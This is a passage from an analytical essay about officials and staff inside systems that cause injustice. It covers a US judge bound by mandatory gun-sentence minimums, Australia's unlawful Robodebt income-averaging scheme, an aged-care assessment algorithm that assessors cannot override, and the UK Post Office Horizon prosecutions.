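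Congress made the other change in the First Step Act of 2018, which did roughly what Cassell had asked. The 25-year term now applies only if the defendant commits the new gun offence after an earlier conviction under the same section has become final. Three counts like Angelos's would carry 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 years. The Act also shortened some minimums for drug offenders with earlier convictions and widened the *safety valve*, which lets a judge go below a drug minimum if the defendant has a limited record, did not use violence and tells the government what he knows. But Congress did not apply the new gun rule to people already sentenced, so it would not have shortened Angelos's term.

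Mandatory minimums remain common. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Mandatory Minimum Penalties* for fiscal 2025 counts 66,662 federal cases, of which 13,926, or 21 per cent, involved an offence carrying one. A third of those defendants were exempted from the minimum. The other 9,300 or so, roughly one in seven of everyone sentenced, received an average of 158 months. Those who were exempted averaged 74 months, but the two groups had committed different crimes, so the exemptions do not account for the whole difference.

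Very few of these people faced close to 55 years. In the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Mandatory Minimum Penalties in Drug Trafficking Cases*, also for 2025, a third of defendants faced a ten-year minimum, a fifth faced five years, and only about 2 per cent faced fifteen years or more. Angelos's case shows how the law could bind a judge, but not how large such disagreements usually are.

According to the same fact sheet, the share of defendants who escaped fell from 40.9 per cent in fiscal 2023 to 37.0 per cent in fiscal 2024 and 33 per cent in 2025. Nearly all of the drop came from the safety valve. The Supreme Court's narrow reading of the widened version in March 2024 may explain part of the drop, but the mix of cases could also have changed.

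### From the judge to the prosecutor

The 1968 statute let a judge impose any sentence from one to ten years for a first gun offence. Each time Congress raised the minimum, it reduced the judge's discretion and made the prosecutor's choice of charges matter more. Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah, whom Cassell quotes, explained in 1993 that a mandatory minimum applies only if the prosecutor decides to charge the offence or allege the facts that trigger it.

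The prosecutors in Angelos's case first offered to recommend 15 years if he pleaded guilty to one drug count and one gun count. If he refused, they said, they would add charges that could carry more than 100 years. He refused, and they raised the number of gun counts from one to five. As far as Cassell could tell, they had found no new evidence and added the charges only because he would not plead guilty. He later offered to plead guilty to three counts, but they turned him down. The jury acquitted him on two of the gun counts and convicted him on the other three. The third gun conviction raised his sentence from about 36 years to 61.

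Other prosecutors might never have brought these charges. Judges in other districts had told Cassell that an offender like Angelos would not have faced several gun counts there. He cites Commission studies which found that in 1991 prosecutors initially charged only about 45 per cent of eligible drug offenders under the statute, and later dropped the charge for about a quarter of those. In 2000 only 10 to 30 per cent of eligible offenders received the extra term. Those figures are old, and policy has changed several times since. In 2013, for example, Attorney General Eric Holder told prosecutors to leave drug quantities out of some low-level charges so that the minimum would not apply, and in 2017 Attorney General Jeff Sessions reversed the policy.

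So charging decisions and plea bargains soften the rule, probably by more than the sentencing data show, because the data don't count a defendant as having escaped a minimum if the prosecutor never filed the charge. But they do little to restore the judge's influence. A defendant can also escape a minimum by helping to investigate others, but the judge can go below the minimum for that help only if the prosecutor asks. In 2025, 15 per cent of defendants facing minimums escaped by this route alone, slightly more than the 14 per cent who relied only on the safety valve. Minimums may also fall on the wrong people. Cassell quotes the law professor Stephen Schulhofer's argument that clearly guilty repeat offenders will plead guilty to avoid a minimum, while first offenders with a plausible defence are more likely to insist on a trial and risk the full term.

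This makes it harder to claim that the system acted against the people who ran it. It acted against the judge and, to differing degrees, against the jurors who replied. But the prosecutors, whose choices did more than the judge's to produce Angelos's sentence, had asked for an even longer one.

### The case for obeying

The best defence of Cassell's decision is that a judge's own idea of a just sentence should not decide the case. A judge who could set aside any penalty he found too harsh would have more say over punishment than the legislature, but voters could not remove him for his choices as they can members of Congress. Cassell accepted this, writing that the Constitution required him to follow the law and not his "personal views about what the law ought to be".

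The jurors' answers support this defence more than they support Angelos's case. Nine people heard the same evidence and learned the same facts about his record, and the sentences they suggested ranged from 5 years to 50. If judges vary half as much, a defendant's punishment could depend heavily on which judge he got. Giving judges more discretion would also affect defendants who attract less sympathy than a young man who sold marijuana. Most of the judges surveyed in 2010 thought the minimum for receiving child pornography was too high as well, and many voters who sympathized with Angelos might not want judges to act on that view.

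After a divided Supreme Court read the law to require stacking, Congress had years to correct that reading and instead raised the term for later counts from 20 years to 25. I think this weakens the objection that Congress never really chose 55 years for someone like Angelos. The objection has some basis, since Congress passed the original law in a day, without hearings, and the same Congress set up the commission whose guidelines would have added only two years for the guns.

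The claim that fixed penalties treat people equally is harder to defend. If prosecutors in one district file three gun counts and those in another file none, sentences vary by prosecutors' office instead of by judge. A judge has to give public reasons that a higher court can review, while a prosecutor usually doesn't have to explain leaving a charge out. The argument from democracy still holds, since prosecutors answer to an elected president, but it supports letting Congress set the penalty much more than it supports letting a local prosecutor choose among penalties that are decades apart.

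Cassell also had two kinds of considered wishes. He wanted Angelos to serve no more than 18 years. He also wanted to work in a court where judges follow statutes and precedents they disagree with, partly because he would want other judges to do so when he agreed with the law and they did not. He would count as a human component who opposed the system's action if asked only about the sentence, but as one who supported it if asked whether a judge in his position should impose it. Both answers were sincere, so anyone assessing whether the court served his interests has to specify which kind of wish they mean.

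The second wish could also become an excuse, because anyone who carries out a harsh rule can claim to value rules. Cassell's claim is credible because he took so much trouble within the law. He questioned the jurors, reduced every part of the sentence that he could, and sent his opinion to the officials who had the power to change the result. His reason for obeying also depends on the rule being lawful. He tested the statute against the Constitution and the Supreme Court's decisions before he applied it, and the same respect for law would be a reason not to obey an official instruction that had no legal basis.

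## Officials who warned against the debt scheme they administered

A valid statute required Judge Cassell to impose a sentence he thought unjust, but no statute authorized Robodebt, the scheme under which Australian officials demanded welfare debts from July 2015 to November 2019. Some of those officials had objected before it began. The scheme compared benefit records with tax records and sent demands to hundreds of thousands of current and former recipients of income support. In 2022 a newly elected government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, to investigate the scheme. The former judge Catherine Holmes led it.

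### How averaging created debts

Income support in Australia depends on what a person earns in each fortnight. Someone who earns nothing in a fortnight can receive the full payment even if she earned well earlier in the year, because the payment is meant to support people while they are short of money. But employers report to the tax office only a total for a period, which can be the whole financial year. Robodebt divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period and treated the result as the person's actual income for each fortnight.

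Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, the first half of the Australian financial year, then loses her job and claims benefits until June. Her employer reports the A$26,000 as income for the whole year. Her benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and earning A$1,000 in a fortnight would have cancelled it (the real rules are more complicated).

| Period | Actual earnings per fortnight | Benefit per fortnight | Earnings the system assumes | Debt |
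|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December (13 fortnights) | A$2,000 | none | A$1,000 | none |
| January to June (13 fortnights) | A$0 | A$500 | A$1,000 | 13 × 500 = A$6,500 |

She reported her income correctly and owes nothing, but she gets a demand for A$7,150, including the scheme's 10 per cent penalty. If her employer had reported the dates she worked, the system would have spread the money over 13 fortnights and found no overpayment. Exact dates would not have helped a casual worker whose hours changed every week. Some of the people who received demands had been overpaid, but averaging could not show which ones.

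*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, a 2023 post on the law blog barnoldlaw, reproduces the Royal Commission's overview, which explains why so few people stopped this from happening. A letter told the recipient to go online and explain the discrepancy. The system averaged her income if she did not reply, but it also did so if she logged on and correctly confirmed that she had earned A$26,000, and nobody had warned her that it would. Staff had deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters. Many letters went to old addresses, and in the pilots of 2015 only about 40 per cent of people made contact.

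### The checks that disappeared

The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, had matched tax and benefit data for years. Before Robodebt, a mismatch was only a reason to investigate. Each year compliance officers reviewed the 20,000 or so files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide more specific pay records. Officers sometimes used averaging, often after the recipient agreed that it matched what she earned.

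An officer's doubts used to lead to a phone call, but under Robodebt the debt went ahead unless the recipient could disprove it. The income could be up to five years old, although the department's website had told people to keep their payslips for only six months. In court submissions published by Victoria Legal Aid, one recipient's lawyers said the department asked her employer for information only after she sued.

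The expected savings depended on removing this work. The government planned to review 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years and save A$1.1 billion, or about A$1,270 for each. But officers had already examined the most promising files from those years, and the Commission thought these reviews had probably recovered most of the money. In September 2016 the department moved from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, which matched the number of files its officers used to review in a year. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system.

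Official counts of the people affected differ. Bill Shorten, the minister for government services, said there were 433,000 victims, according to The New Daily (2023), while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number above 500,000. The higher figure may count debts instead of people. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* gives the total demanded as A$1.73 billion. The New Daily reports that the government wrongly collected more than A$750 million of it from 381,000 people, or roughly A$2,000 each. It later promised to cancel every debt based on averaging and repay the money, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The Royal Commission also heard from Kathleen Madgwick, whose 22-year-old son Jarrad killed himself in 2019 after learning of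 a debt.

### How the legal objection vanished

The compliance branch of Human Services designed the scheme, but a separate department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare policy. The designers were the first to have doubts. In 2014 Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the branch, was uneasy that nobody had tested the proposal with lawyers, policy staff or outsiders. Her colleague Jason Ryman, a director, agreed but felt pressed for time.

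Social Services objected to the proposal on legal grounds. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) lists the warnings that the Commission found. In November 2014 David Mason, an acting director, wrote that the proposal was flawed because averaging "does not accord with legislation". The department's lawyers raised the same concern. In January 2015 Andrew Whitecross, an acting group manager, told Human Services that his department did not support the proposal, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, emailed her concerns about averaging. Murray Kimber, a branch manager, drafted an email saying that the proposal fundamentally changed how the system assessed income and that current law did not support it, but this wording was removed in editing.

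The objection still reached a minister, Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later Prime Minister. In February 2015 he received a briefing paper saying that his department thought the law would have to change. On 20 February he agreed that officials should develop the proposal and work on the necessary legislation. Eleven days later, the version of the proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. A bill would have had to change the basis of payments made years earlier, and the Commission was certain that it would have met opposition inside and outside Parliament.

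Two inquiries have explained those eleven days differently. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible for the proposal at Human Services, told Kimber and another Social Services official that the scheme would not use averaging, although he knew it would be central. Wilson also accepted similar assurances. The Royal Commission had thought it "not credible" that anyone closely involved believed averaging had been dropped, because the number of planned reviews had not changed and the expected savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. Both accounts may be partly right, since Withnell could have misled people who had good reason to doubt him.

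The anti-corruption commission thought Morrison was unlikely to have noticed that the need for legislation was missing, although he had seen the February briefing. His portfolio had 51 proposals in that budget, and he relied on his department and on a summary from the Finance Department. The Royal Commission had found that he had at some point expressed a wish to avoid legislation. Morrison denied this under oath, and every official who gave evidence to the later investigation said he had not expressed that wish to them. Cabinet's expenditure committee approved the scheme on 25 March 2015.

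### Colleen Taylor's emails

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, saw the problem in her daily work. In early 2016, months before the online system went national, she wrote to her supervisor and to the help desk for compliance staff, but her messages changed nothing. Macdonald quotes her complaint that staff were "being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists", which she called a fraudulent act.

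By January 2017 newspapers were full of stories about false debts. Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, emailed her staff that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated and recovered debts. Taylor knew this was untrue. The exhibits in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Day 19 − Hearing Block 2* (2022) include her reply, headed "Respectful correction to Message from the Secretary". The Canberra Times reports that she described herself as a loyal employee who had only ever raised concerns inside the department. She wrote that somebody was misleading Campbell, and that the way staff calculated debts had changed dramatically within 18 months.

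Officials wrote several drafts of a reply. Taylor then met senior officials, who assured her that they were considering her suggestions. She retired in July 2017, convinced that nothing would change, and the scheme continued for more than two years. Her email had allowed that Campbell might not know what was happening below her, an innocent explanation that became much harder to maintain once Campbell had received the email. When Campbell testified in 2022, the Commission's lawyer suggested to her that she had not been concerned about the accuracy of the debts, according to InQueensland's *Robodebt bureaucrats not troubled by accuracy doubts raised over welfare debts* (2022).

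Other staff besides Taylor had doubts about the scheme. Luke Baker, who reviewed disputed decisions, testified that the basis of the debts seemed "bizarre or magical" (Bannister, *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*). Staff who asked questions were repeatedly told that the system was working as intended. Riotact (2023) quotes a former Centrelink employee who said that colleagues at one service centre had considered averaging illegal and unfair from the first day. Melissa Donnelly, national secretary of the public service union, said that every frontline worker she had spoken to thought it obvious that the system would not work. The level of agreement among compliance staff is unknown, however, because nobody surveyed them as a whole, and people who write to an inquiry or complain to a union are more likely than others to have objected.

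Targets added to the pressure. A former compliance officer, testifying under a pseudonym about his work in 2015, described a "total obsession" with performance indicators and said that people who raised concerns were in effect told to shut up. The anti-corruption commission found that Malisa Golightly, a senior manager, had pushed her staff to deliver the scheme within unrealistic time limits and early cost predictions, despite concerns that warranted independent legal advice.

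### Warnings from outside the department

Staff were not the only ones to object once the online system was running. Most of the warnings below come from Macdonald's list.

| Date | Warning | Who received it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | The tax office was concerned about the use of its data | Human Services | The scheme continued |
| December 2016 | The national body for welfare charities described inaccurate debts and people who had received no warning | Minister for Human Services | The government attacked its critics in the media |
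| July 2017 | A tax official asked the department to stop using the data unless it explained how | Human Services | The department insisted on continuing |
| July 2017 | The barrister Peter Hanks argued at a conference that averaging was unlawful | Campbell, through a department lawyer | The scheme continued |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers advised that a recipient's court challenge had some prospect of success | Human Services | The department dropped her debt |
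| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment without other evidence | Services Australia, the renamed department | The scheme ended in November |

The department avoided a Federal Court ruling on averaging by dropping the debt in 2019, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022). Public criticism had led the department to pause the online system in January 2017 to improve it, but the improvements left averaging in place.

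The system restarted after an investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which independently examines complaints about government. Social Services gave the Ombudsman a new legal opinion that approved averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. When the investigators pressed for earlier advice, officials also handed over the 2014 objection, but falsely said that Human Services had since changed its plans to address it. InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022) reports that senior Human Services figures effectively co-wrote the Ombudsman's report, and that one of them, Jason McNamara, readily admitted trying to influence it.

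The Ombudsman's staff still had doubts, but the final report omitted questions about legality that had appeared in the draft. Mr Glenn, from the Ombudsman's office, testified that he could not reach a definite view and chose not to comment (The New Daily, *Senior official claims department was double crossed on legality of robodebt*, 2023). He accepted that he should have said so clearly. The omission had almost the same effect as a finding in the department's favour. Ministers used the report to defend the scheme, and even the anti-corruption commission's history of events states that the Ombudsman found it consistent with the law.

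### What the inquiries found

In July 2023 the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In a sealed chapter it referred individuals to other bodies for possible action. The Australian Public Service Commission investigated whether 16 current and former officials had breached the public service code of conduct. In September 2024 it found that twelve of them had committed 97 breaches, according to The New Daily's *Department bosses named in scathing robodebt report* (2024). The twelve included Campbell and her successor, Renée Leon. Parliament had amended the law weeks earlier to make clear that such an inquiry could make findings about former department heads.

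The National Anti-Corruption Commission considered six people and published its findings in March 2026. It found that Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by misleading Social Services in 2015, as had Wilson by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared Campbell, Morrison, the Human Services lawyer Annette Musolino and the Social Services official Catherine Halbert of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

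These results differ less than they appear to. The anti-corruption commission agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms, but serious maladministration is not necessarily corruption, and to find a person corrupt it had to establish dishonesty or another form of corrupt conduct by that person. It also quoted Justice Murphy, who had approved a class action settlement in 2021 and remarked that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation. An official who never asked whether a scheme was lawful could therefore help cause the same harm without being found corrupt. The independent politician Kate Chaney drew a similar lesson in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), blaming a culture of compliance rather than "a couple of bad actors".

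### Did the scheme serve senior officials?

The department may have acted against its junior staff but in the interests of some senior officials. Senior officials could gain from delivering the savings ministers wanted, while junior ones had to answer the telephone. The New Daily's *Bureaucrat’s days numbered, as Robodebt reveals bigger issues* (2023) describes Campbell's "phenomenal rise" and reports that she later had a job at the Defence Department paying nearly A$1 million a year. The code of conduct inquiry blamed some officials' "dogged pursuit" of a government priority. Andrew Podger, a former public service commissioner, argued that department heads had become too responsive to ministers since five-year terms replaced their permanent appointments. In his view, their insecurity also discouraged the managers below them from giving honest advice.

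The officials who removed averaging from the Cabinet document in 2015 took away ministers' chance to decide whether they wanted it, so responsiveness to ministers does not excuse what they did. There is a respectable case for such responsiveness, because voters elect ministers, and permanent officials who could ignore ministers would be hard to remove.

Officials did not divide neatly by rank. Several of the early objectors were managers, and Wilson, a deputy secretary, questioned averaging in January 2015 but misled the Ombudsman about it two years later. The inquiries did not prove that anyone was promoted because of Robodebt. The anti-corruption commission attributed much of Withnell's conduct to his branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law, its failure to involve the department's own lawyers properly, and the rushed timetable. These explanations do not rule out ambition, because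 an official with a deadline has a reason not to ask a lawyer a question that might stop the project.

Junior staff also had reasons to go along with the scheme. Some still wanted anonymity when they wrote to the Royal Commission because they feared reprisals. Neilson (2026), in *Robodebt whistleblower alleges workplace mistreatment*, reports that Jeannie-Marie Blake, another compliance officer, is suing the government over mistreatment that she says followed her complaints. The allegations are not yet proven. If they are typical, a compliance officer's considered wish was to stop the false debts, but her material welfare depended on processing them quietly. The conflict was partly within each officer as well as between her and her superiors. Resigning would have resolved it for her, but would hardly have affected the scheme, which needed fewer officers to produce more debts.

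Career interests probably explain the scheme's survival better than its origin. If the officials had described averaging honestly in February 2015, they would have lost one budget proposal. By early 2017, honesty would have meant admitting mistakes about nearly 100,000 people, and by 2019 it would have meant refunding hundreds of millions of dollars. Each month, candour became more damaging to anyone who had defended the scheme. Punishment was also slow, with the conduct findings coming nine years after Cabinet approved the scheme and the corruption findings eleven years after, by which time Withnell and Wilson had retired.

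### The aged-care assessment tool

Since November 2025 Australians have been arguing about another automated system whose results staff cannot override. The Integrated Assessment Tool is used to decide how much government-funded care an older person receives at home. A trained assessor enters the person's answers to questions about their health, mobility and circumstances, and an algorithm assigns a level of funding. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports evidence given to a Senate inquiry that assessors lost the power to override the tool's classifications and priority ratings on 1 November 2025. The decision to remove that power was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had recently recommended that the benefits agency consult frontline staff on new programs, and that the government publish the rules of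 its automated systems so that independent experts could examine them.

Sam Rae, the aged care minister, told Parliament in February 2026 that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input", because it relies on what assessors document (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). His answer doesn't contradict the complaint, which is about what happens after the assessor enters the information. In *Senate Speech*, Senator Paul Scarr gave the example of a person with motor neurone disease who asked for more support and got a result recommending less.

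It is hard to say how often the tool is wrong. An outside organization reviewed the data used to train the algorithm, but no independent clinicians checked its results before it went live, according to Senate evidence in BD Times' *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, an industry body, says it has more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, but that figure doesn't give an error rate without the total number of assessments. The government points to the low rate of formal reviews. The opposition, in The Nationals' *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, says requests for review have risen nearly six-fold in a year. Both claims could be true, and frail people may accept a wrong result because appealing is too much effort.

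Official bodies have taken the concerns seriously. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) confirms that the Ombudsman decided in April to investigate the tool. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists the tool's flaws among the problems that may be weakening the home care program.

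The health department began its own three-month review in June but excluded human oversight from it (Egan, 2026, *Human oversight not part of IAT review*). The department did let staff correct errors in an assessment, which helps when someone has entered the wrong information but not when the assessor disagrees with the result. Despite the government's opposition, the Senate then passed a bill to restore the override, and Rae promised a different form of human oversight (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). The bill still had to pass the lower house, where the government has a majority. In late July Liao reported that assessors still could not change a classification they thought wrong.

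Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, has compared the tool to Robodebt, according to HelloCare (2026). The two are alike in that staff can see an error but cannot correct it. But Robodebt was unlawful and demanded money from people who often owed nothing, while critics of the aged-care tool mainly dispute its accuracy and object to the lack of an override. There is an argument for limiting overrides, because two assessors may judge the same person differently, as Cassell's jurors did. The Senate's bill would also tend to raise costs, because it would let assessors correct a result only when the tool had underestimated someone's needs. Unlike Robodebt, the new system still has a trained person examine every case. The department could ask each assessor to record the level of care she would have chosen, count how often assessors disagreed with the tool, and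 have independent clinicians check a sample of those cases.

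## Post Office managers prosecuted on the evidence of the software they used

Unlike Robodebt's compliance officers, who did not have to pay the false debts they processed, the people who ran post office branches in Britain had to pay for their accounting software's errors. Courts convicted many of them of theft or false accounting. The Independent's *Dozens thought about suicide due to Post Office Horizon scandal, report finds* reports that about 1,000 were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015.

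Most branches belonged to *subpostmasters*, self-employed managers who worked under contract to the state-owned Post Office. They usually ran a shop on the same premises and had often put their savings into the business. The software, Horizon, came from the Japanese company Fujitsu.

### How a shortfall could appear

Horizon began to replace paper accounts in 1999. Staff entered each transaction on a touchscreen. If a clerk sold £10 of stamps, Horizon took £10 off the branch's recorded stock and added £10 to its recorded cash. At the end of each accounting period, the manager counted the branch's cash and stock. If Horizon showed £30,000 in cash and she counted £28,000, she had a shortfall of £2,000.

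A £2,000 shortfall could mean that someone had stolen the money, handed out too much change or typed the wrong amount. It could also mean that Horizon's figure was wrong, and nobody could tell which by counting the cash.

One of the clearest faults is named after Dalmellington, a Scottish village where a manager reported it in October 2015. She was moving £8,000 in cash from her main branch to a smaller one she also served. When she scanned the barcode on the pouch and pressed Enter, the screen didn't change, so she pressed Enter again, and Horizon recorded a new delivery each time.

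| Times she pressed Enter | Cash Horizon added | Cash in the pouch | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | £8,000 | £8,000 | none |
| Twice | £16,000 | £8,000 | £8,000 |
| Four times, as happened | £32,000 | £8,000 | £24,000 |

Fujitsu then found 112 occurrences of the fault over five years. The Post Office or the branches had already corrected 108 of them, which gives some support to the Post Office's claim that its checks caught errors. But staff had been correcting this fault for five years before anyone identified the cause. *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019), an appendix to a High Court judgment, lists it among many others, most of which were harder to spot than four identical deliveries.

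### Why the manager had to pay

The traditional contract made subpostmasters responsible for losses caused by their own "negligence, carelessness or error", and for all losses caused by their assistants. The Post Office could not watch thousands of tills, so it had reason to make subpostmasters pay for carelessness. But it usually treated a shortfall as the subpostmaster's debt unless she could explain it, even when the shortfall existed only in Horizon and no money had been lost.

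Horizon also made a shortfall hard to dispute. From 2005 managers could no longer set a disputed sum aside in the branch accounts while somebody looked into it. To complete the accounts and keep trading, a manager had to put in her own money or accept the sum as a debt to the Post Office. Some managers who could not afford either recorded in Horizon that the cash was there, hoping the error would be found. This was false accounting, a crime a manager could commit even when no money was missing.

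### Seema Misra's conviction

Seema Misra took over the branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, in 2005, and her accounts were short from the start. She put in her own money, borrowed from relatives and suspected her staff of stealing. She also signed accounts that overstated her cash. In January 2008 Post Office auditors found about £74,000 missing.

Seema Misra admitted false accounting but denied theft, and her trial began in October 2010. The Post Office, which claimed to have lost the money, investigated and prosecuted her itself, as it could in England and Wales. Her lawyers argued that Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, might be at fault and repeatedly asked for more of its data. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, testified for the prosecution about the system's reliability. The jury convicted her of theft, and she was eight weeks pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months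 in prison.

Shortly before the trial, Jenkins had described in writing a newly discovered fault in Horizon Online, the version that replaced the original in 2010. A copy reached Jarnail Singh, a Post Office lawyer, but nobody gave it to the defence. Misra had used the older version, so this fault could not have caused her shortfall, but it would have helped her lawyers question the Post Office's assurances about the software. Singh denied knowing about the document at the time, and Jenkins said nobody had properly explained the duties of an expert witness to him.

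After the verdict Singh told colleagues he hoped it would dissuade other defendants from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon". In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of Misra and 38 others. It held that the Post Office's failure to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems had made fair trials impossible, and that the prosecutions were an affront to the public conscience. Misra was still asking for accountability in 2026, as quoted in Eastern Eye's *Post Office scandal inquiry 'could face delay without extra funding'*.

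### What the other groups knew and wanted

Branch managers knew their figures did not add up, but seldom knew why. They wanted to find the error and stay in business. Helpline staff often had little to offer beyond standard instructions. Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in Hampshire, said following their advice doubled her shortfall. BBC News reports that the Post Office prosecuted her in 2006 over £36,000.

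Fujitsu's engineers had much better information. In 2006 one of them, Anne Chambers, wrote that a fault which could disrupt transfers between counters had existed for years and affected "a number of sites most weeks". Engineers like her wanted to close each fault report and keep the system running. The company wanted to protect a valuable contract, under which it could be penalised for poor service.

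The Post Office's investigators wanted admissions and repayment. The one who examined Hamilton's accounts reported finding no evidence of theft, but the Post Office charged her with it. It dropped that charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting, and would not accept a plea that blamed the computer. Gary Thomas, another investigator, told the public inquiry that recovering money counted towards bonuses. He and his colleagues may still have believed the managers were guilty. Thomas called them crooks in an email years after Hamilton's case, and someone who believes that every unexplained shortfall is theft has little reason to check the software.

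In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that Jenkins had failed to disclose faults he knew about and that the Post Office should not use him as a witness again. Clarke's advice helped to stop most prosecutions. But the Post Office did not give the advice to people it had already convicted, and it became public only in 2020.

Executives wanted the subsidized business to cover its own costs, and public doubts about Horizon threatened that goal. In 2012 the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight to examine managers' complaints, but it ended their work in 2015 after they became increasingly critical. Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal* reports that Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster who led the campaign, told the inquiry he was sure that the Post Office and civil servants were "briefing ministers in the direction they wanted".

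The inquiry's chair, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that Fujitsu employees knew of the faults and that Post Office officials "should have known", according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. He was also satisfied that some employees of both companies knew of faults in the version of Horizon introduced in 2010, as BBC News' *Five things we now know about the Post Office scandal* reports. He has not yet published his findings on individual executives.

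### Remote access

Fujitsu's support engineers could alter a branch's accounts from their own offices, although prosecutors often reasoned that only branch staff could have done so. The engineers needed some access of this kind to repair damaged records. But in the original version of Horizon, they could make a transaction they inserted look like the work of somebody in the branch, and the manager might never find out.

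Staff at both companies discussed this power at a meeting in 2010, while deciding how to deal with the fault Jenkins had described, which hid discrepancies from branches. One proposed solution was for Fujitsu to write the missing amounts into the branch accounts. The meeting notes record worries about the morality of changing a branch's data without telling the branch, and that publicity could affect court cases about Horizon.

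Even so, the Post Office went on denying that remote access was possible. In January 2015 its chief executive, Paula Vennells, was preparing to appear before a committee of MPs. She emailed her staff to ask for the true answer but added, "I need to say no it is not possible". She told the inquiry she had been trying to get at the facts, but an employee reading that email would have known which answer she wanted. Later in 2015 Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, described remote access on the BBC programme *Panorama*.

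Such changes may have caused few shortfalls, though the number is unclear. Remote access mattered in court even if it caused none in a particular branch, because a jury could no longer infer from the records alone that the manager or her staff had made every entry.

### Why managers thought they were alone

Martin Griffiths had run a branch in Ellesmere Port for years without accounting trouble when shortfalls began in 2009. The Justice Gap's *‘Profoundly disturbing’ human impact of Horizon IT scandal laid bare* reports that he called the helpline repeatedly and was left feeling that nobody else had the problem. By 2013 the shortfalls exceeded £102,000, and he had used his own and his parents' savings to cover them. The Post Office then held him partly responsible for money taken in a robbery in which he was injured, and gave him notice. He killed himself in September 2013.

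Many other managers also heard that no other branch was affected. Helpline staff may sometimes have believed this, since they dealt with one caller at a time and fault reports at Fujitsu would not necessarily reach them. But the Post Office and Fujitsu together had records from the whole network, while a manager had only her own. The claim was also evidence against her, because if Horizon worked everywhere else, the most likely explanations were that she was careless or dishonest.

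Managers did have an organization that could have brought them together, the National Federation of SubPostmasters, but it supported Horizon. In 2015 its general secretary, George Thomson, defended the system to MPs. By then the federation relied on the Post Office for money, and the High Court later found that it was not independent.

The subpostmasters became less isolated in 2009, when the magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven of them and Bates helped to found the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance. Voice works only if the members of a system know that others share their complaint, and it helps if they can share the cost. Lee Castleton, a manager in Yorkshire, fought the Post Office alone over a shortfall of about £26,000. He lost in 2007, owing some £321,000 in costs, and went bankrupt. A decade later 555 people sued together and won, but most of their £58 million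 settlement went on legal fees, which none of them could have paid alone.

### The presumption that computers work

Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who wanted to use a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought this rule burdensome and of little use, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. Courts went back to presuming that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not.

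The prosecution had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but it did not have to prove that Horizon worked until the defence had produced some evidence of a fault. Most of that evidence was in Fujitsu's error records, and a defendant who did not know what the records contained could not easily say which ones she needed. A judge might then regard her request as a fishing expedition. So a manager needed some evidence of faults before she could get the records that would show them, and the Post Office's assurance that other branches had no trouble made that first evidence harder to find.

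There is a reasonable case for some presumption that computer records are reliable, because courts use them constantly and most trials would stall if an expert had to vouch for every phone bill. Horizon also handled the vast majority of transactions correctly. But general reliability is weak evidence that a shortfall which has already attracted an investigator's attention is real. Suppose the software produces a million monthly branch accounts and creates a large false shortfall in 1,000 of them, while thieves cause another 500. The software is right 99.9 per cent of the time, but it has caused two-thirds of the large shortfalls (1,000 ÷ 1,500).

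BCS (2025), the professional body for computing, has called for a review of the presumption that computers work correctly. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence in 2025, but the law does not seem to have changed so far. A modest reform would require anyone who relies on complex software in court to disclose the software's known faults, its error logs and who can alter its data. The presumption could still apply to simple devices. This would add work for prosecutors, though less than certifying every computer would, and it would have helped Misra's lawyers considerably.

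### The court's findings

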